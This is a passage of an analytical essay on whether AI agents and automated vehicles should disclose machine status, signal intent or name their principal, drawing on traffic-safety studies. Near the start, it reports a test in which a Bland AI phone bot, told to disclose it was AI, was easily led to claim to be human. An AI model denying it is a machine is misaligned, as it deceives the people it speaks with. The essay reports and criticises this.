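None of these arguments justifies a machine in claiming to be human. AB 410 separated the duty to disclose at the start from the duties to answer truthfully when asked and not to mislead. Nearly all the objections above are to the first duty. Once someone asks whether they are dealing with a machine, the operator can no longer say that it doesn't matter to them. The hardest case is an artist whose work depends on doubt about whether a bot is human, but even that bot could decline to answer.

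Hardly anyone disputes that a machine should answer truthfully when asked whether it is one, but this is harder to program than an opening announcement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observes that an announcement is fairly simple to program because it comes before the human has said anything. A truthful answer has to hold up throughout the conversation. The committee recounts WIRED's test of a customer service bot from Bland AI, in a mock call from a dermatology office to a patient named Jessica. The bot was instructed to disclose that it was AI, but the testers easily got it to claim to be human. At one point it said that Jessica "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent".

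Bystanders can't ask a passing car whether it is driving itself, but they can look through the windscreen to see if anyone is at the wheel. Leaving the car unmarked merely withholds information, whereas putting a mannequin in the driver's seat would be a lie. A phone bot's "umm" is somewhere in between, because it states nothing false but might still breach a duty not to mislead.

A rule requiring machines to disclose their status only when asked would satisfy most of the objections to labels. But people are unlikely to ask unless they are already suspicious, and the members of r/changemyview apparently were not.

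## The case for signalling intent or ownership instead of machine status

The third position is that agents should signal their intent or ownership because this is more useful to bystanders than machine status. A pedestrian at a crossing wants to know whether the next car will stop. Knowing that a computer is driving helps only a little, because automated cars don't always yield. A signal that the car is about to stop would help much more. If the car hits the pedestrian anyway, they need to know who is responsible, and knowing that a computer was driving doesn't establish that either.

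Signalling intent gives bystanders more information, which can conflict with the case for leaving automated cars unmarked. If only automated cars have a light that means "about to yield", anyone who recognises the light also learns that the car is automated. That removes the anonymity that Volvo hoped would protect its cars.

### Reading a car by its movements

Pedestrians already infer most of what a driver intends from whether the car slows, how far away it stops and whether it edges forward. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) describes such movements as pedestrians' main source of information. In staged encounters where a "ghost driver" hid in an adapted seat so that the car looked empty, researchers found that pedestrians used largely the same cues.

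*External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022), a review of the arguments for and against exterior displays, gives good reasons to expect this. Waves and nods are rare in today's traffic. Pedestrians often can't see the driver at night or when the sun is on the windscreen, and they manage to cross anyway. In one study the review cites, pedestrians usually didn't notice the automated car's features, and they hardly changed how they walked even when the driver's seat was empty. On this view, a car that brakes early and stops well short of the crossing has already shown its intent, so an extra light is a gimmick.

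But people misread movements too. De Winter and Dodou point to an analysis of 56 European junction crashes in which vehicles hit pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming the driver had seen them. Those were ordinary cars, and automated ones may be harder to read. When researchers showed 1,104 people animated clips of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop, few understood the movement. Many thought the car was steering around them or had malfunctioned. Someone who sees a car creep forward may also wonder whether a driver has made a mistake or a computer is imitating one. In that case, they need to know the car's machine status to work out its intent.

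### Status, intent and advice

An eHMI could clear up some of this ambiguity, but only if it carries the right message. The main candidates are:

- *Status*: a turquoise lamp that shines while the automated driving system is on.
- *Intent*: the word "Braking", or a band of light that pulses when the car is about to yield.
- *Advice*: the word "Walk", which tells pedestrians what to do.
- *Detection*: "I see you", for a pedestrian whom the car's sensors have picked up.

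Advice is the easiest message to act on, since the pedestrian doesn't have to work out what the car's plans mean for them. It has to be worded carefully, because people shown the word "Go" have disagreed about whether it was an instruction to them or a statement of what the car would do. A traffic light can safely display "Walk" because it also stops the other cars, but a car controls only its own movement. If it stops and displays "Walk" while a second car is approaching in the next lane, its advice could get someone killed. The advice is also wrong if it is read by another pedestrian who is about to step in front of other traffic. "Braking" would still be true in both cases.

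Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested almost exactly this situation. They had 45 people aged 20 to 28 wear virtual-reality headsets with eye trackers and cross a road where automated cars approached in two lanes at about 14 km/h. The cars yielded in one lane but not in the other. Depending on the trial, the cars in each lane had no display, displays describing the car ("Braking" or "Driving"), or displays advising the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop").

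People decided faster when only cars in the near lane had displays. They waited 11.7 seconds on average when no car had a display, 8.9 seconds with "Braking" and "Driving", and 7.6 seconds with "Walk" and "Stop". They also rated the advice as more useful and satisfying.

However, "Walk" misled more participants than "Braking" when the cars that kept going had no display. Ye and colleagues counted participants as misled if they spent unusually little time both watching the dangerous lane and waiting to cross it. When only the far lane's cars yielded, "Walk" in that lane misled 24 of the 45 participants, while "Braking" misled 5. When only the near lane's cars yielded, "Walk" misled 19 and "Braking" misled 7.

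The results were more mixed when cars in both lanes had displays. When the near lane yielded, "Braking" misled about 30% of participants and "Walk" only 4%, the reverse of the earlier pattern. When the far lane yielded, "Walk" still misled 21 of the 45 if the near lane's cars displayed "Stop", but only 4 if they displayed "Driving". The researchers suggest that people rely less on the other lane's signals when the car they are dealing with has its own, which would explain some of these results but not all. The case against advice is therefore clearest for traffic in which only some cars have displays, and any city that introduced displays would have such traffic for years.

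The experiment also found a drawback to intent signals. With no displays, people cleared the near lane an average of 2.6 seconds before the next car reached the same spot. When cars in one lane had displays of either kind, that gap shrank to between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds, and it was shortest when the near lane's cars displayed "Braking" or "Driving". The researchers treat anything below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. Participants wore headsets and were in no danger, so people may take more care on a real road, but a truthful message about one car does seem to make people less careful about the others.

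### A light that comes on before the brakes

An intent signal is most useful when it tells people something that the car's movements don't yet show. De Winter and Dodou illustrate this with a 2019 virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, in which 28 people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car began to brake 35 metres away, and its display switched to a yielding message at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe sooner with a display than without one, especially when it switched at 50 metres, before the car had begun to slow. A human driver has no standard way to signal yielding before braking, because brake lights face backwards and come on only with the brakes.

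The same feature makes the signal dangerous when it is wrong. In another virtual-reality experiment described in the review, people repeatedly met cars that lit a light strip when they were going to stop. At the 19th encounter, the strip came on but the car kept going. Many participants stepped into the road, and some walked into the virtual car. This could happen even if the light works properly, for example if a car signals that it is stopping for someone further down the road but fails to detect a nearer pedestrian.

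Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, asked whether one intent signal could serve everybody on the road. Their 40 participants took turns as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in virtual reality, with a real bicycle for cycling and a steering wheel for driving. In half of the 18 scenarios, the automated car had a cyan band around it that pulsed when the car was going to yield. The researchers didn't explain the band because they wanted to know whether people would understand it unaided.

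People in all three roles preferred the car with the light. Their average feeling of safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3, trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5, and mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8 out of 20. The effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. At a junction where each car had to wait for another until the automated one gave way, drivers set off 1.3 seconds sooner with the light. Cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer to enter their junction with the light, and pedestrians' timings did not change significantly.

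The automated car in Colley and colleagues' experiment always yielded in the end, so participants had no chance to wrongly trust a light on a car that didn't stop. The experiment also doesn't show that signalling intent is better than signalling status, because it compared an intent light with no intent light. The car they picture also has a separate light near its rear-view mirror to mark it as automated.

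### What researchers agree on, and what reaches the road

Tran and colleagues looked for consensus in 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 on exterior vehicle displays. The reviews among them broadly agree that a vehicle should inform people rather than advise them, even though pedestrians sometimes prefer instructions. The reviews also favour simple visual cues that show what the vehicle will do.

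Researchers still disagree about whether cars need displays or whether their movement is enough. Tran and colleagues think researchers should instead ask when displays help, whom they help and which ones work. A display may help in a car park, where nobody is sure who goes first, but add nothing at a junction with traffic lights. Turn signals had a similar history, starting out as optional extras for drivers who already used hand signals.

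Agreement among reviews is weaker evidence than it may seem. The studies measured such different things that Tran and colleagues decided they could not pool the results. Of the 620 publications, 424 dealt with pedestrians and only 51 with cyclists, and just 10 studied places where automated vehicles were already operating or undergoing road tests. Virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while tests with physical vehicles give more mixed results. De Winter and Dodou describe a trial on busy city streets in which participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the car's light strip, though most liked the idea.

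Companies have put a much narrower range of messages on the road than carmakers have shown in concept vehicles, and most are plainer. The concept vehicles have included an Audi that uses a laser to spell "Stop!" for pedestrians, a Jaguar with virtual eyes, and a car that smiles. According to Tran and colleagues, the robotaxis of Baidu and its Chinese competitor Pony.ai rely mainly on their movements to communicate, and Amazon's Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators.

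Waymo has gone further. In 2020 it put an LED dome on the roof that displayed an identifier so that riders could find their car. By 2023 the dome could also display symbols warning that a pedestrian was crossing or that someone was getting in or out, and it could warn cyclists with a message when a door was about to open. The company added sounds for communicating with emergency crews too. The dome began as a service to riders and only later became useful to bystanders. The door warning is a good example of an intent signal, since a cyclist who sees it can steer clear without knowing who is driving.

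Researchers have converged on signalling intent, but the rules and standards written specifically for automated vehicles mostly concern status. Singapore's 2024 rules for trials provide for distinctive lighting in automated mode, a draft Chinese standard specifies marker lamps, and SAE has a recommended practice for them. One likely reason for this difference is that a status lamp is either on or off, whereas the public would have to learn what a set of intent signals means. Older lighting rules also limit intent signals. For instance, one UN regulation allows vehicles to project symbols onto the road only in white.

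Tran and colleagues recommend a small, standard set of cues to both status and intent, with room for extra signals where a particular place or group of people needs them. Their review is good support for signalling intent, but not for signalling it instead of status.

### Knowing whom to complain to

Signalling ownership has a much longer history than signalling intent, because number plates already make vehicles traceable whether a person or software is driving. A robotaxi's plate leads to a company that should have records of the trip, but the plate on a privately owned car leads to an owner who may have been in the car without driving it. Someone still has to establish whether the software was driving.

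Small drones are a harder case because nobody can read a plate on a machine 100 metres up. Under the Remote ID rule, which the US Federal Aviation Administration published in 2021, most drones must broadcast a radio message containing an identifier, the drone's position and speed, and the position of the control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive the message. Only the agency and the authorities it works with can match the identifier to a registered owner, so a neighbour can report a drone without learning the operator's name. The rule makes drones traceable without requiring the message to indicate whether a person or software is flying.

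A drone's serial number is most useful for complaints made afterwards. It gives little comfort to a walker startled by a drone overhead. The control station's position can help straight away, because it may lead to a person who can bring the drone down.

For AI agents that phone or write to people, the equivalent is to name the principal, the person or organisation they act for, as European law already requires of online advertising. A shop assistant who receives a refund request from an agent needs to know which customer it is for, and can then check the purchase. If the receipt is genuine, it hardly matters whether software wrote the request. Naming the principal would also have helped the restaurant in VentureBeat's November 2018 test of Duplex, where the voice said it was booking for "a client" without naming the client.

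Naming the principal would not have prevented the deception, though, and might have made it worse. A human assistant would also say "I'm calling for Ms Ortiz", so a host who hears this true statement in a natural voice has even less reason to suspect a machine.

### Waving at a passenger

Cars have a similar problem, because neither an intent light nor a number plate shows a pedestrian that the person behind the wheel isn't driving. The pedestrian might then act on a passenger's wave, which is the danger ADAC wants marker lamps to prevent.

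Defenders of intent signals can reply that people give more weight to what the car does than to what someone inside it does. De Winter and Dodou report that participants in a 2022 online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues were unwilling to cross in front of a car that was driving off, even when the driver made eye contact. If the car's movements and its display both show that it is not yielding, a passenger's wave should seldom persuade people to cross.

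In the same experiment, however, eye contact made people noticeably more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. Observers in a car park also found that pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of their encounters with vehicles. A passenger's glance is therefore most likely to mislead at low speed and close range, when pedestrians can't be sure from the car's movements whether it will wait.

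A signal that a vehicle has detected a pedestrian could provide part of the information the pedestrian is looking for. In *What externally presented information do VRUs require*, Merat, Louw and colleagues surveyed 664 people during trials of driverless shuttles in France, Switzerland and Greece between 2014 and 2016. Respondents considered it most important to be told that the vehicle had detected them, and they generally preferred lights and beeps to text or speech. In a later virtual-reality study described by de Winter and Dodou, a car responded to pedestrians' hand gestures with the words "I SEE YOU", and the pedestrians stopped gesturing sooner because they knew the car had recognised their gestures.

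Signalling intent helps when a pedestrian waves at the car, but it works less well when a passenger does the waving. De Winter and Dodou argue that the driving mode matters most when people need to know who is in control and what to expect of the occupants, as when two vehicles are each waiting for the other to go. A police officer could also use the mode to decide whether to fine someone for phoning in the driver's seat, and a display reading "Braking" would not provide that information.

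The need for a status signal depends on the vehicle. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody in it who could be mistaken for the driver, so a pedestrian may need only signals of intent and detection. In a Level 3 car, the person at the wheel may be driving on one street and reading on the next, and only a status signal would show whether the person or the car is driving.

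## Whether a label changes how people drive and walk near an automated vehicle

ADAC wants marker lamps partly so that human drivers can adapt to automated cars, but Volvo left its cars unmarked because it worried about how drivers would react. Both assume that people behave differently around a car they know is driving itself. Researchers have tested this assumption on American highways, in driving simulators and at pedestrian crossings, usually by changing a car's appearance and watching what people do.

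### A mock self-driving car in Maryland

The best evidence from real traffic comes from *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026), a study that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration commissioned, and published in June 2026. The researchers drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland highways in 2019, sometimes as an ordinary car and sometimes disguised as a self-driving one.

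The car had Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, so a human was always the driver. To disguise it, the researchers wrapped the car in large lettering that read "self-driving" and "automated vehicle", and put a pod of equipment on the roof. An illuminated sign on the back of the pod could read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

The researchers combined three appearances (no signs, "ON" signs and "OFF" signs) with two driving styles. In the manual style, the driver kept both hands visible on the wheel, let the speed vary and went up to 5 mph over the limit. In the automated style, Super Cruise kept the car exactly at the limit while the driver's hands stayed out of sight. This 3 × 2 design let the researchers separate the effect of the signs from that of the driving. They made eight trips in each of the six combinations, all in daylight and fair weather.

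The same researcher drove every trip, wearing sunglasses and avoiding eye contact. A second sat behind tinted glass in the back and recorded how drivers behaved as they passed on the left. Sensors measured the gaps to the vehicles in front and behind. Pooling the two driving styles gives these results:

| Behaviour of other drivers | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
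| Looked at the car for over 2 seconds | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 354 of 1,246 (28.4%) | 404 of 1,312 (30.8%) |
| Looked surprised | 1 of 1,200 (0.1%) | 49 of 1,246 (3.9%) | 88 of 1,312 (6.7%) |
| Changed lanes away from the car | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 54 of 1,300 (4.2%) | 74 of 1,386 (5.3%) |
| Tailgated | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 105 of 743 (14.1%) | 72 of 705 (10.2%) |
| Cut in closely | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 58 of 455 (12.7%) | 59 of 414 (14.3%) |

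Passing drivers were about ten times as likely to stare at the car when it displayed either sign (758 of 2,558, against 35 of 1,200 with no sign). Twenty drivers waved or gestured at the labelled car, and people in 28 vehicles appeared to photograph it, but nobody did either when it had no sign. Drivers also took longer to pass the labelled car, averaging 5.5 to 6 seconds instead of about 4.5, and were nearly twice as likely to move a lane further away (128 of 2,686, against 31 of 1,231).

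It is harder to say whether the signs made the road more dangerous. Jenness and colleagues cite earlier research that links looking away from the road ahead for more than two seconds to a higher risk of crashing, and a driver filming the next lane is a worry. But drivers who moved over left the car more room.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference in tailgating or cut-ins between the labelled and unlabelled car. They counted drivers as tailgating if they stayed less than one second behind the car for at least 20 seconds, and as cutting in if they entered its lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of it. But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect, since the counts are compatible with anything from about 2 percentage points fewer cut-ins around the labelled car to 5 points more.

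### An automated car or just an odd one

In 2019, no self-driving cars were on sale in the United States, and nobody was testing them in the Washington area. A car with a pod on its roof and writing down its sides might have drawn stares regardless of the words. Jenness and colleagues didn't include the obvious control, an equally strange car with signs unrelated to automation, though they suggest it for future research.

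Their "OFF" sign is a partial substitute, because the car looked almost identical with either sign lit. More drivers looked surprised when the sign read "ON", and fewer tailgated, though the wording should have made no difference if they were reacting only to the car's strangeness. The researchers take this as evidence that people also responded to what the sign meant.

That is reasonable, but the evidence is limited. The researchers compared "ON" with "OFF" on eight measures and found significant differences on two, surprise and tailgating. The difference in surprise remains significant after correcting for the eight comparisons, but the observer who judged people's expressions knew which sign was lit. The researchers had planned to have the expressions coded from video by colleagues who didn't know, but no camera they tried could capture passing drivers clearly enough. The tailgating figures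 come from radar, so the observer couldn't have biased them, but that difference would not remain significant after the correction.

Drivers followed the "ON" car about as closely as the unmarked one, and the "OFF" car had the most tailgaters. So the study doesn't show that telling people a machine is driving makes them keep their distance. Perhaps seeing a self-driving car with its automation off irritated some drivers, but the difference in tailgating between the "OFF" car and the unmarked one could easily be chance.

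Both signs had about the same effect on staring and passing time. Drivers may have been reacting to the car's odd appearance or to the idea that it could drive itself, but whether it was supposedly doing so at that moment made little difference. This finding is relevant to the choice between a permanent badge and a lamp that switches on and off with the system. However, the results are hard to apply to a marker lamp because it is far less conspicuous than a car covered in lettering. A lamp would presumably attract fewer stares, but fewer people would notice or understand it.

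The data were seven years old when the report came out, and by then robotaxis were familiar in several American cities. Drivers who see automated cars every day probably stop staring at them, but they also learn how the cars behave, and some may take advantage of that. A study done while the cars are still new can therefore overstate some effects of a label and miss others.

*ADS Marker Lamps* (2025), written by Mercedes-Benz employees, reports trials of the lamps with a specially equipped fleet on public roads in the United States and Germany. It concludes that switching the lamps on does not impede traffic or cause unnecessary risk to others. These trials are more relevant to the lamps than tests with a disguised Cadillac, but they come from a company that has already adopted the lamps.

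### Following a marked car in a simulator

Simulators let researchers repeat exactly the same encounter with and without a label. Fuest, Feierle and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways*, put 40 people in a simulator and analysed the data from 38 of them. Each participant met an automated car in three situations, once with a cyan light strip in its rear window and once without. The car always obeyed the rules in a way likely to annoy the driver behind:

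- After some roadworks, it stayed at 60 km/h because no sign had lifted the limit, while traffic in the other lanes sped up to 100.
- In a traffic jam, it left such a large gap that other cars kept pulling in ahead of it.
- On an open stretch, it indicated that it wanted to change lanes but never found a gap it considered large enough.

Marking the car with a strip made no significant difference to how closely other drivers followed it or how soon they overtook it. They found its behaviour just as disturbing and inappropriate with the strip as without it. Fuest and colleagues suggest that drivers could already tell the car was automated from how it drove, or that people are used to coping with odd drivers.

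The experiment could have missed a real effect, though. The researchers lost the driving data from 25 trials to simulator faults, and they could compare overtaking times only for people who overtook both the marked and the unmarked car. That left 11 people in the traffic jam scenario and 9 in the lane-change scenario.

Even so, 66% of participants wanted automated cars to carry a mark. Many of them said it would help them judge what the car would do, although it had not changed their behavior in the study. They may have been wrong about its value, or they may have expected it to become useful once they learned how such cars behave. Each person saw each situation only twice, which left little time to learn.

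Before the experiment, the researchers also asked German driving instructors on Facebook about a mark that people already understand, the sign on a driving-school car. Of the 40 who gave usable answers, 52.5% preferred to drive without the sign and 27.5% preferred to have it. Some said it made other drivers more considerate and less likely to honk, but more complained that other drivers were less considerate and took more risks, such as cutting in too closely.

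Both Walsh and the UK government compare labels on automated cars to learner plates, and these instructors have seen what happens around a car with one, though forty replies from Facebook groups are not a representative sample. Other drivers may well see a learner plate as a warning that they are about to be held up, and they could see a label on a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit the same way.

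Among simulator studies, one from Rome shows the clearest safety benefit from a label. In *A Driving Simulator Study on the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles*, Calvi, D'Amico and colleagues (2022) had people follow a conventional car, an unmarked automated car and an automated car with a sign in its rear window. The car in front braked hard at a motorway work zone with a 60 km/h limit. The 38 drivers in the analysis reacted in an average of 1.60 seconds behind the unmarked automated car and 1.15 seconds behind the marked one. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 7.5 metres in that 0.45 seconds.

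That is a substantial improvement, but it didn't leave drivers with more room. The shortest time gap between the two cars was practically the same, averaging 1.28 seconds behind the marked car and 1.31 behind the unmarked one. Emergency braking was also more common behind the marked car, at 58% against 45%, which could be a problem for the next vehicle behind. Calvi and colleagues think the sign may have made people more attentive, and wonder whether the effect would last once they were used to it. All the participants were aged 22 to 33.

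### Why some drivers get closer

How people follow automated cars matters because human drivers often hit them from behind. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, cite an analysis in which the most common crash between human-driven and automated cars was a human driver hitting a stationary automated car.

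In their own simulator experiment, 47 people followed a car that looked either automated or ordinary and that had either an automated or a human driving style. Like the Maryland study, this separated appearance from behaviour. The researchers then fitted a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, to each drive. In a simplified form, it is:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

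Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed they want to reach, and s the gap to the car in front. The gap they want, s\*, depends on the distance they leave when stationary (s₀), the time gap they like to keep when moving (T) and how fast they are closing on the car in front (Δv). The remaining terms describe how hard they are willing to accelerate (a) and brake (b), and how sharply they ease off near their desired speed (δ). A label could change some of these values but not others, which an average of distances might not reveal.

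In a driving simulator, people stopped about 1.5 metres closer to a car that looked automated, which Reddy and colleagues interpret as a sign of trust. They also report in their abstract that people kept shorter time gaps behind automated cars, but appearance had no significant effect on time gap in their regressions. Familiarity with the simulator seems to have mattered more than appearance, since people stopped between 2.1 and 2.8 metres closer on their second and fourth drives than on their first.

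Reddy and colleagues also describe a 2020 field test by Zhao and colleagues that may explain why so many studies find little effect on average. When drivers could recognise the car ahead as automated, those who trusted the technology followed it more closely and sceptics stayed further back. The two groups didn't differ when they couldn't recognise it. A label can therefore change how nearly everyone drives without changing the average following distance. If crashes come mainly from people who get too close, a label could raise the risk of a crash even when the average stays the same.

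### Recognising automation without a label

A label adds little if people can already tell that a car is automated. *Human driver reaction to L3 vehicles in mixed traffic*, a poster by Stange, Kühn and Vollrath from the European research project L3Pilot, describes a simulator experiment in which 51 people met cars with a correct label, an incorrect label or none. Participants recognised the Level 3 cars by how they drove, and felt as safe around them as around human drivers. The label also influenced their judgements, depending on the car's behaviour, so the researchers recommend that any label show the current driving mode to avoid confusion.

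The cars in the simulator followed scripts that made automated driving fairly easy to tell from human driving, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the video experiment, in which people could hardly distinguish automated lane changes from manual ones. When the limit fell to 80 km/h, for instance, the "automated" car had reached that speed by the time it got to the sign, while the "human" one was still doing 85 or 90 km/h 125 metres past it. How much a label adds will depend on how distinctively manufacturers make their automated cars drive.

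In TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), all the cars drove identically, so drivers could not identify the automated ones by how they drove. TRL, a British transport research company, ran the trial for GATEway, a project on automated vehicles in Greenwich. TRL told 60 drivers that automated cars avoid risks and obey the law, and showed them how to spot one by the sensor on its roof. In some drives the sensor sat on a prominent rack, and in others it was directly on the roof and harder to see.

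At a busy junction, drivers pulled out into slightly smaller gaps when 80% of the passing cars were automated (4.42 seconds on average) than when 20% were (4.62 seconds). How easily they could recognise the automated cars made no significant difference to these gaps. When few cars were automated, though, drivers made more false starts (pressing the accelerator without managing to cross) if those cars were easy to recognise.

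TRL also gave participants a chance to pull out in front of an approaching car on a dual carriageway. Out of 120 drives with each type of car, they pulled out in 21 when the car was obviously automated, 15 when it was less obviously automated, and 9 when it was an ordinary car. This pattern would be expected if recognising an automated car encourages people to pull out, but TRL considered the numbers too small for a proper test. Its participants also tended to be patient and careful drivers, who are presumably the least likely to pull out. Because the trial compared two levels of visibility, it can't show what would happen if automated cars had no distinguishing features.

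### Crossing in front of one

Pedestrians who see the label might step out because they expect a computer to stop, or wait longer because they don't trust it.

Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, tested whether a label affects pedestrians' decisions to cross, using a real car on a closed road. A fake driver sat at the wheel, sometimes reading a newspaper, while the person in the passenger seat drove with a joystick. In some trials the car had "self-driving" signs on its roof, or on its bonnet and door. The researchers measured each pedestrian's critical gap, the smallest gap at which they would begin to cross.

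The 24 participants' critical gaps and reported stress did not differ significantly between the ordinary car and the various versions of the automated one. Yet most participants said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them. They may have been mistaken, or the experiment may have been too small or too coarse to detect the effect. Only about half of them thought the car had ever driven itself, so for many the signs hadn't conveyed machine status. In an experiment by Joisten and colleagues, cited by Fuest and colleagues, the car's mode (manual or automated) also had no effect on the gaps pedestrians accepted or on how safe they felt.

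*Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the label much better. The researchers showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight videos of cars meeting pedestrians at crossings. A human drove every car, but for each participant the researchers chose half of the cars at random and described them as self-driving. Any consistent difference in participants' ratings therefore had to come from the description.

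On average, people rated the same encounter as slightly less safe and comfortable when they believed the car was driving itself. Gill and colleagues estimate that a self-driving car would have to allow an extra 0.4 seconds at a crossing to make the average person as comfortable as they are with a human driver. Because opinions vary widely, satisfying 85% of people would take 3.7 extra seconds. Participants rated someone else's crossing and never had to cross a road themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether they would cross differently.

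Some evidence suggests that unease affects crossing. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a virtual-reality experiment from Leeds in which people who thought a vehicle was automated were less likely to cross in front of it. The experiment had only 20 participants, and the comparison depended on what they believed about the vehicle. The paper also cites an online survey of 589 people in China in which those with more trust in automated vehicles were more willing to cross. If trust grows as the cars become familiar, a label that makes people hesitate today could encourage them to step out later.

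Newer experiments often test a display as a whole, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of machine status. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), for example, asked 153 people what they would do at a crossing. The share who would cross immediately rose from 0.65% to 8.5% when the car had an external display. But the display also helped them confirm that the car would yield, so the increase can't be attributed to knowing that a machine was driving.

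### From glances to crashes

These experiments measured behavior that might be loosely related to crashes. None measured whether labels cause or prevent them. A driver with a short time gap has less time to react, but a driver who is paying closer attention needs less time. In Maryland, the signs produced more staring, which is probably bad, and more lane changes away from the car, which may be good, but there is no common scale for combining the two effects.

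Self-reports are even less reliable. Half of the participants in Fuest and colleagues' experiment said they had behaved as usual around the marked car in the simulator, but only 18% expected to do so in real traffic. Most of the rest thought they would be more careful in some way, while 6% said they would take more risks. These predictions could be right, since nobody can get hurt in a simulator, but they could also just reflect how people like to see themselves.

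To settle whether a label changes how people behave near automated cars, researchers would need to compare crash rates between marked and unmarked cars that are otherwise the same. Comparing two companies' existing fleets wouldn't work, because the cars also differ in software, routes and whether anyone is in the driver's seat. A fair test would randomly assign lamps to cars of one Level 3 model running the same software on the same roads. The unmarked cars should have no visible lamp, since people who know what the lamp means would take an unlit one as a sign that a human is driving.

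Researchers would then count how often other road users hit each group of cars per mile driven in automated mode. They would also need to record crashes nearby, because a driver who stares at a turquoise lamp may hit somebody else. The trial would have to last long enough for people to get used to the lamp.

A trial comparing crash rates for marked and unmarked cars would need a very large fleet. By a standard calculation, if the two groups covered equal distances, the trial would need about 630 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in crash rates. Suppose, for illustration, that other road users hit the unmarked cars once every million miles and the marked cars 20% less often. The two groups would then have to drive about 700 million miles in total, or 21 times the distance that Waymo's cars covered in California in the third quarter of 2026.

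## Whether people take advantage of machines they recognise

Crashes are rare, but people could take advantage of a labelled car many times a day without causing one. A driver might cut in ahead of it, or a pedestrian might step out in front of it, because they expect it to brake. Jenness and colleagues found no significant increase in cut-ins around their labelled Cadillac, but Maryland drivers in 2019 had had little chance to learn how a self-driving car would react, and the worry is about what people will do once they have learned.

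### A game of chicken at the crossing

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car that reach a crosswalk together. Each would like to go first, but if neither gives way, the pedestrian gets hurt. Pedestrians today usually yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be "distracted, drunk, or a sociopath" (UC Santa Cruz, *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

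Local custom also affects whether pedestrians step in front of cars. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that where pedestrians normally wait, stepping out is riskier, which gives them another reason to wait. An automated car that always yields does so whatever the local custom, and pedestrians who know this can cross whenever the car has room to brake.

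A worked example, with invented numbers, shows what a label would change. Suppose that crossing now instead of waiting is worth 1 to a pedestrian, and that a collision costs 10,000. If p is the chance that the car doesn't stop, stepping out is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10,000 = 1 − 10,001p

Stepping out has a positive value when p, the chance that the car fails to stop, is below about 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 1,000 and automated cars 1 time in 100,000, stepping out is worth about −9 in front of a human driver and +0.9 in front of an automated car. Pedestrians who can tell the two apart will exploit automated cars at once, even if there is only one in the city.

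If they can't tell them apart, they have to go by the average risk. When a share s of the traffic is automated, this is

p = s/100,000 + (1 − s)/1,000

which falls below 1 in 10,000 only when s is above about 0.91. Until 91% of cars are automated, an unmarked one is safe from exploitation because it might have a human driver.

The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous human drivers are. If they failed to stop only 1 time in 5,000, unmarked automated cars would lose their protection once they made up about 53% of traffic. Above the threshold, anonymity is also worse for pedestrians than labelling. If 95% of traffic were automated and unmarked, pedestrians would step out in front of all cars, including those with human drivers, at an average risk of about 6 in 100,000. Labels would let them step out only in front of automated cars, at a risk of 1 in 100,000.

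All of this assumes that nothing else shows that the car drives itself. A roof sensor, a company logo or an empty driver's seat often does, so a label on a Waymo would add almost nothing.

The example also assumes that pedestrians know the odds. Nobody at the kerb can tell odds of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, so people would have to learn from watching the cars stop or hearing how safe they are. Exploitation would probably build up over months.

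### Less guilt about machines

Pedestrians in the model care only about time and injury. Real people also hold back because they feel guilty or don't want an angry look from a driver, and they might not show machines the same consideration.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people take advantage of machines, using nine online experiments with small sums of money. One was a game of chicken. If both players cooperated, they got 70 points each. If only one did, that player got 20 and the other got 100. If neither did, both got nothing. Among people who believed they were playing a human, 69% cooperated, compared with 56% of those playing an AI. Participants trusted the AI about as much as a human, since 70% expected it to cooperate and 67% expected a human to.

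The gap was wider when people knew their partner had already cooperated. In a game of trust, the second player could either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. 75% shared with a human, but only 34% with an AI. In a game where betraying a cooperative partner would have lost them points, people cooperated with humans and AI at similar rates (86% and 80%), so they don't seem to have been trying to beat the machine just for the sake of it. In another game, people who exploited a generous partner felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

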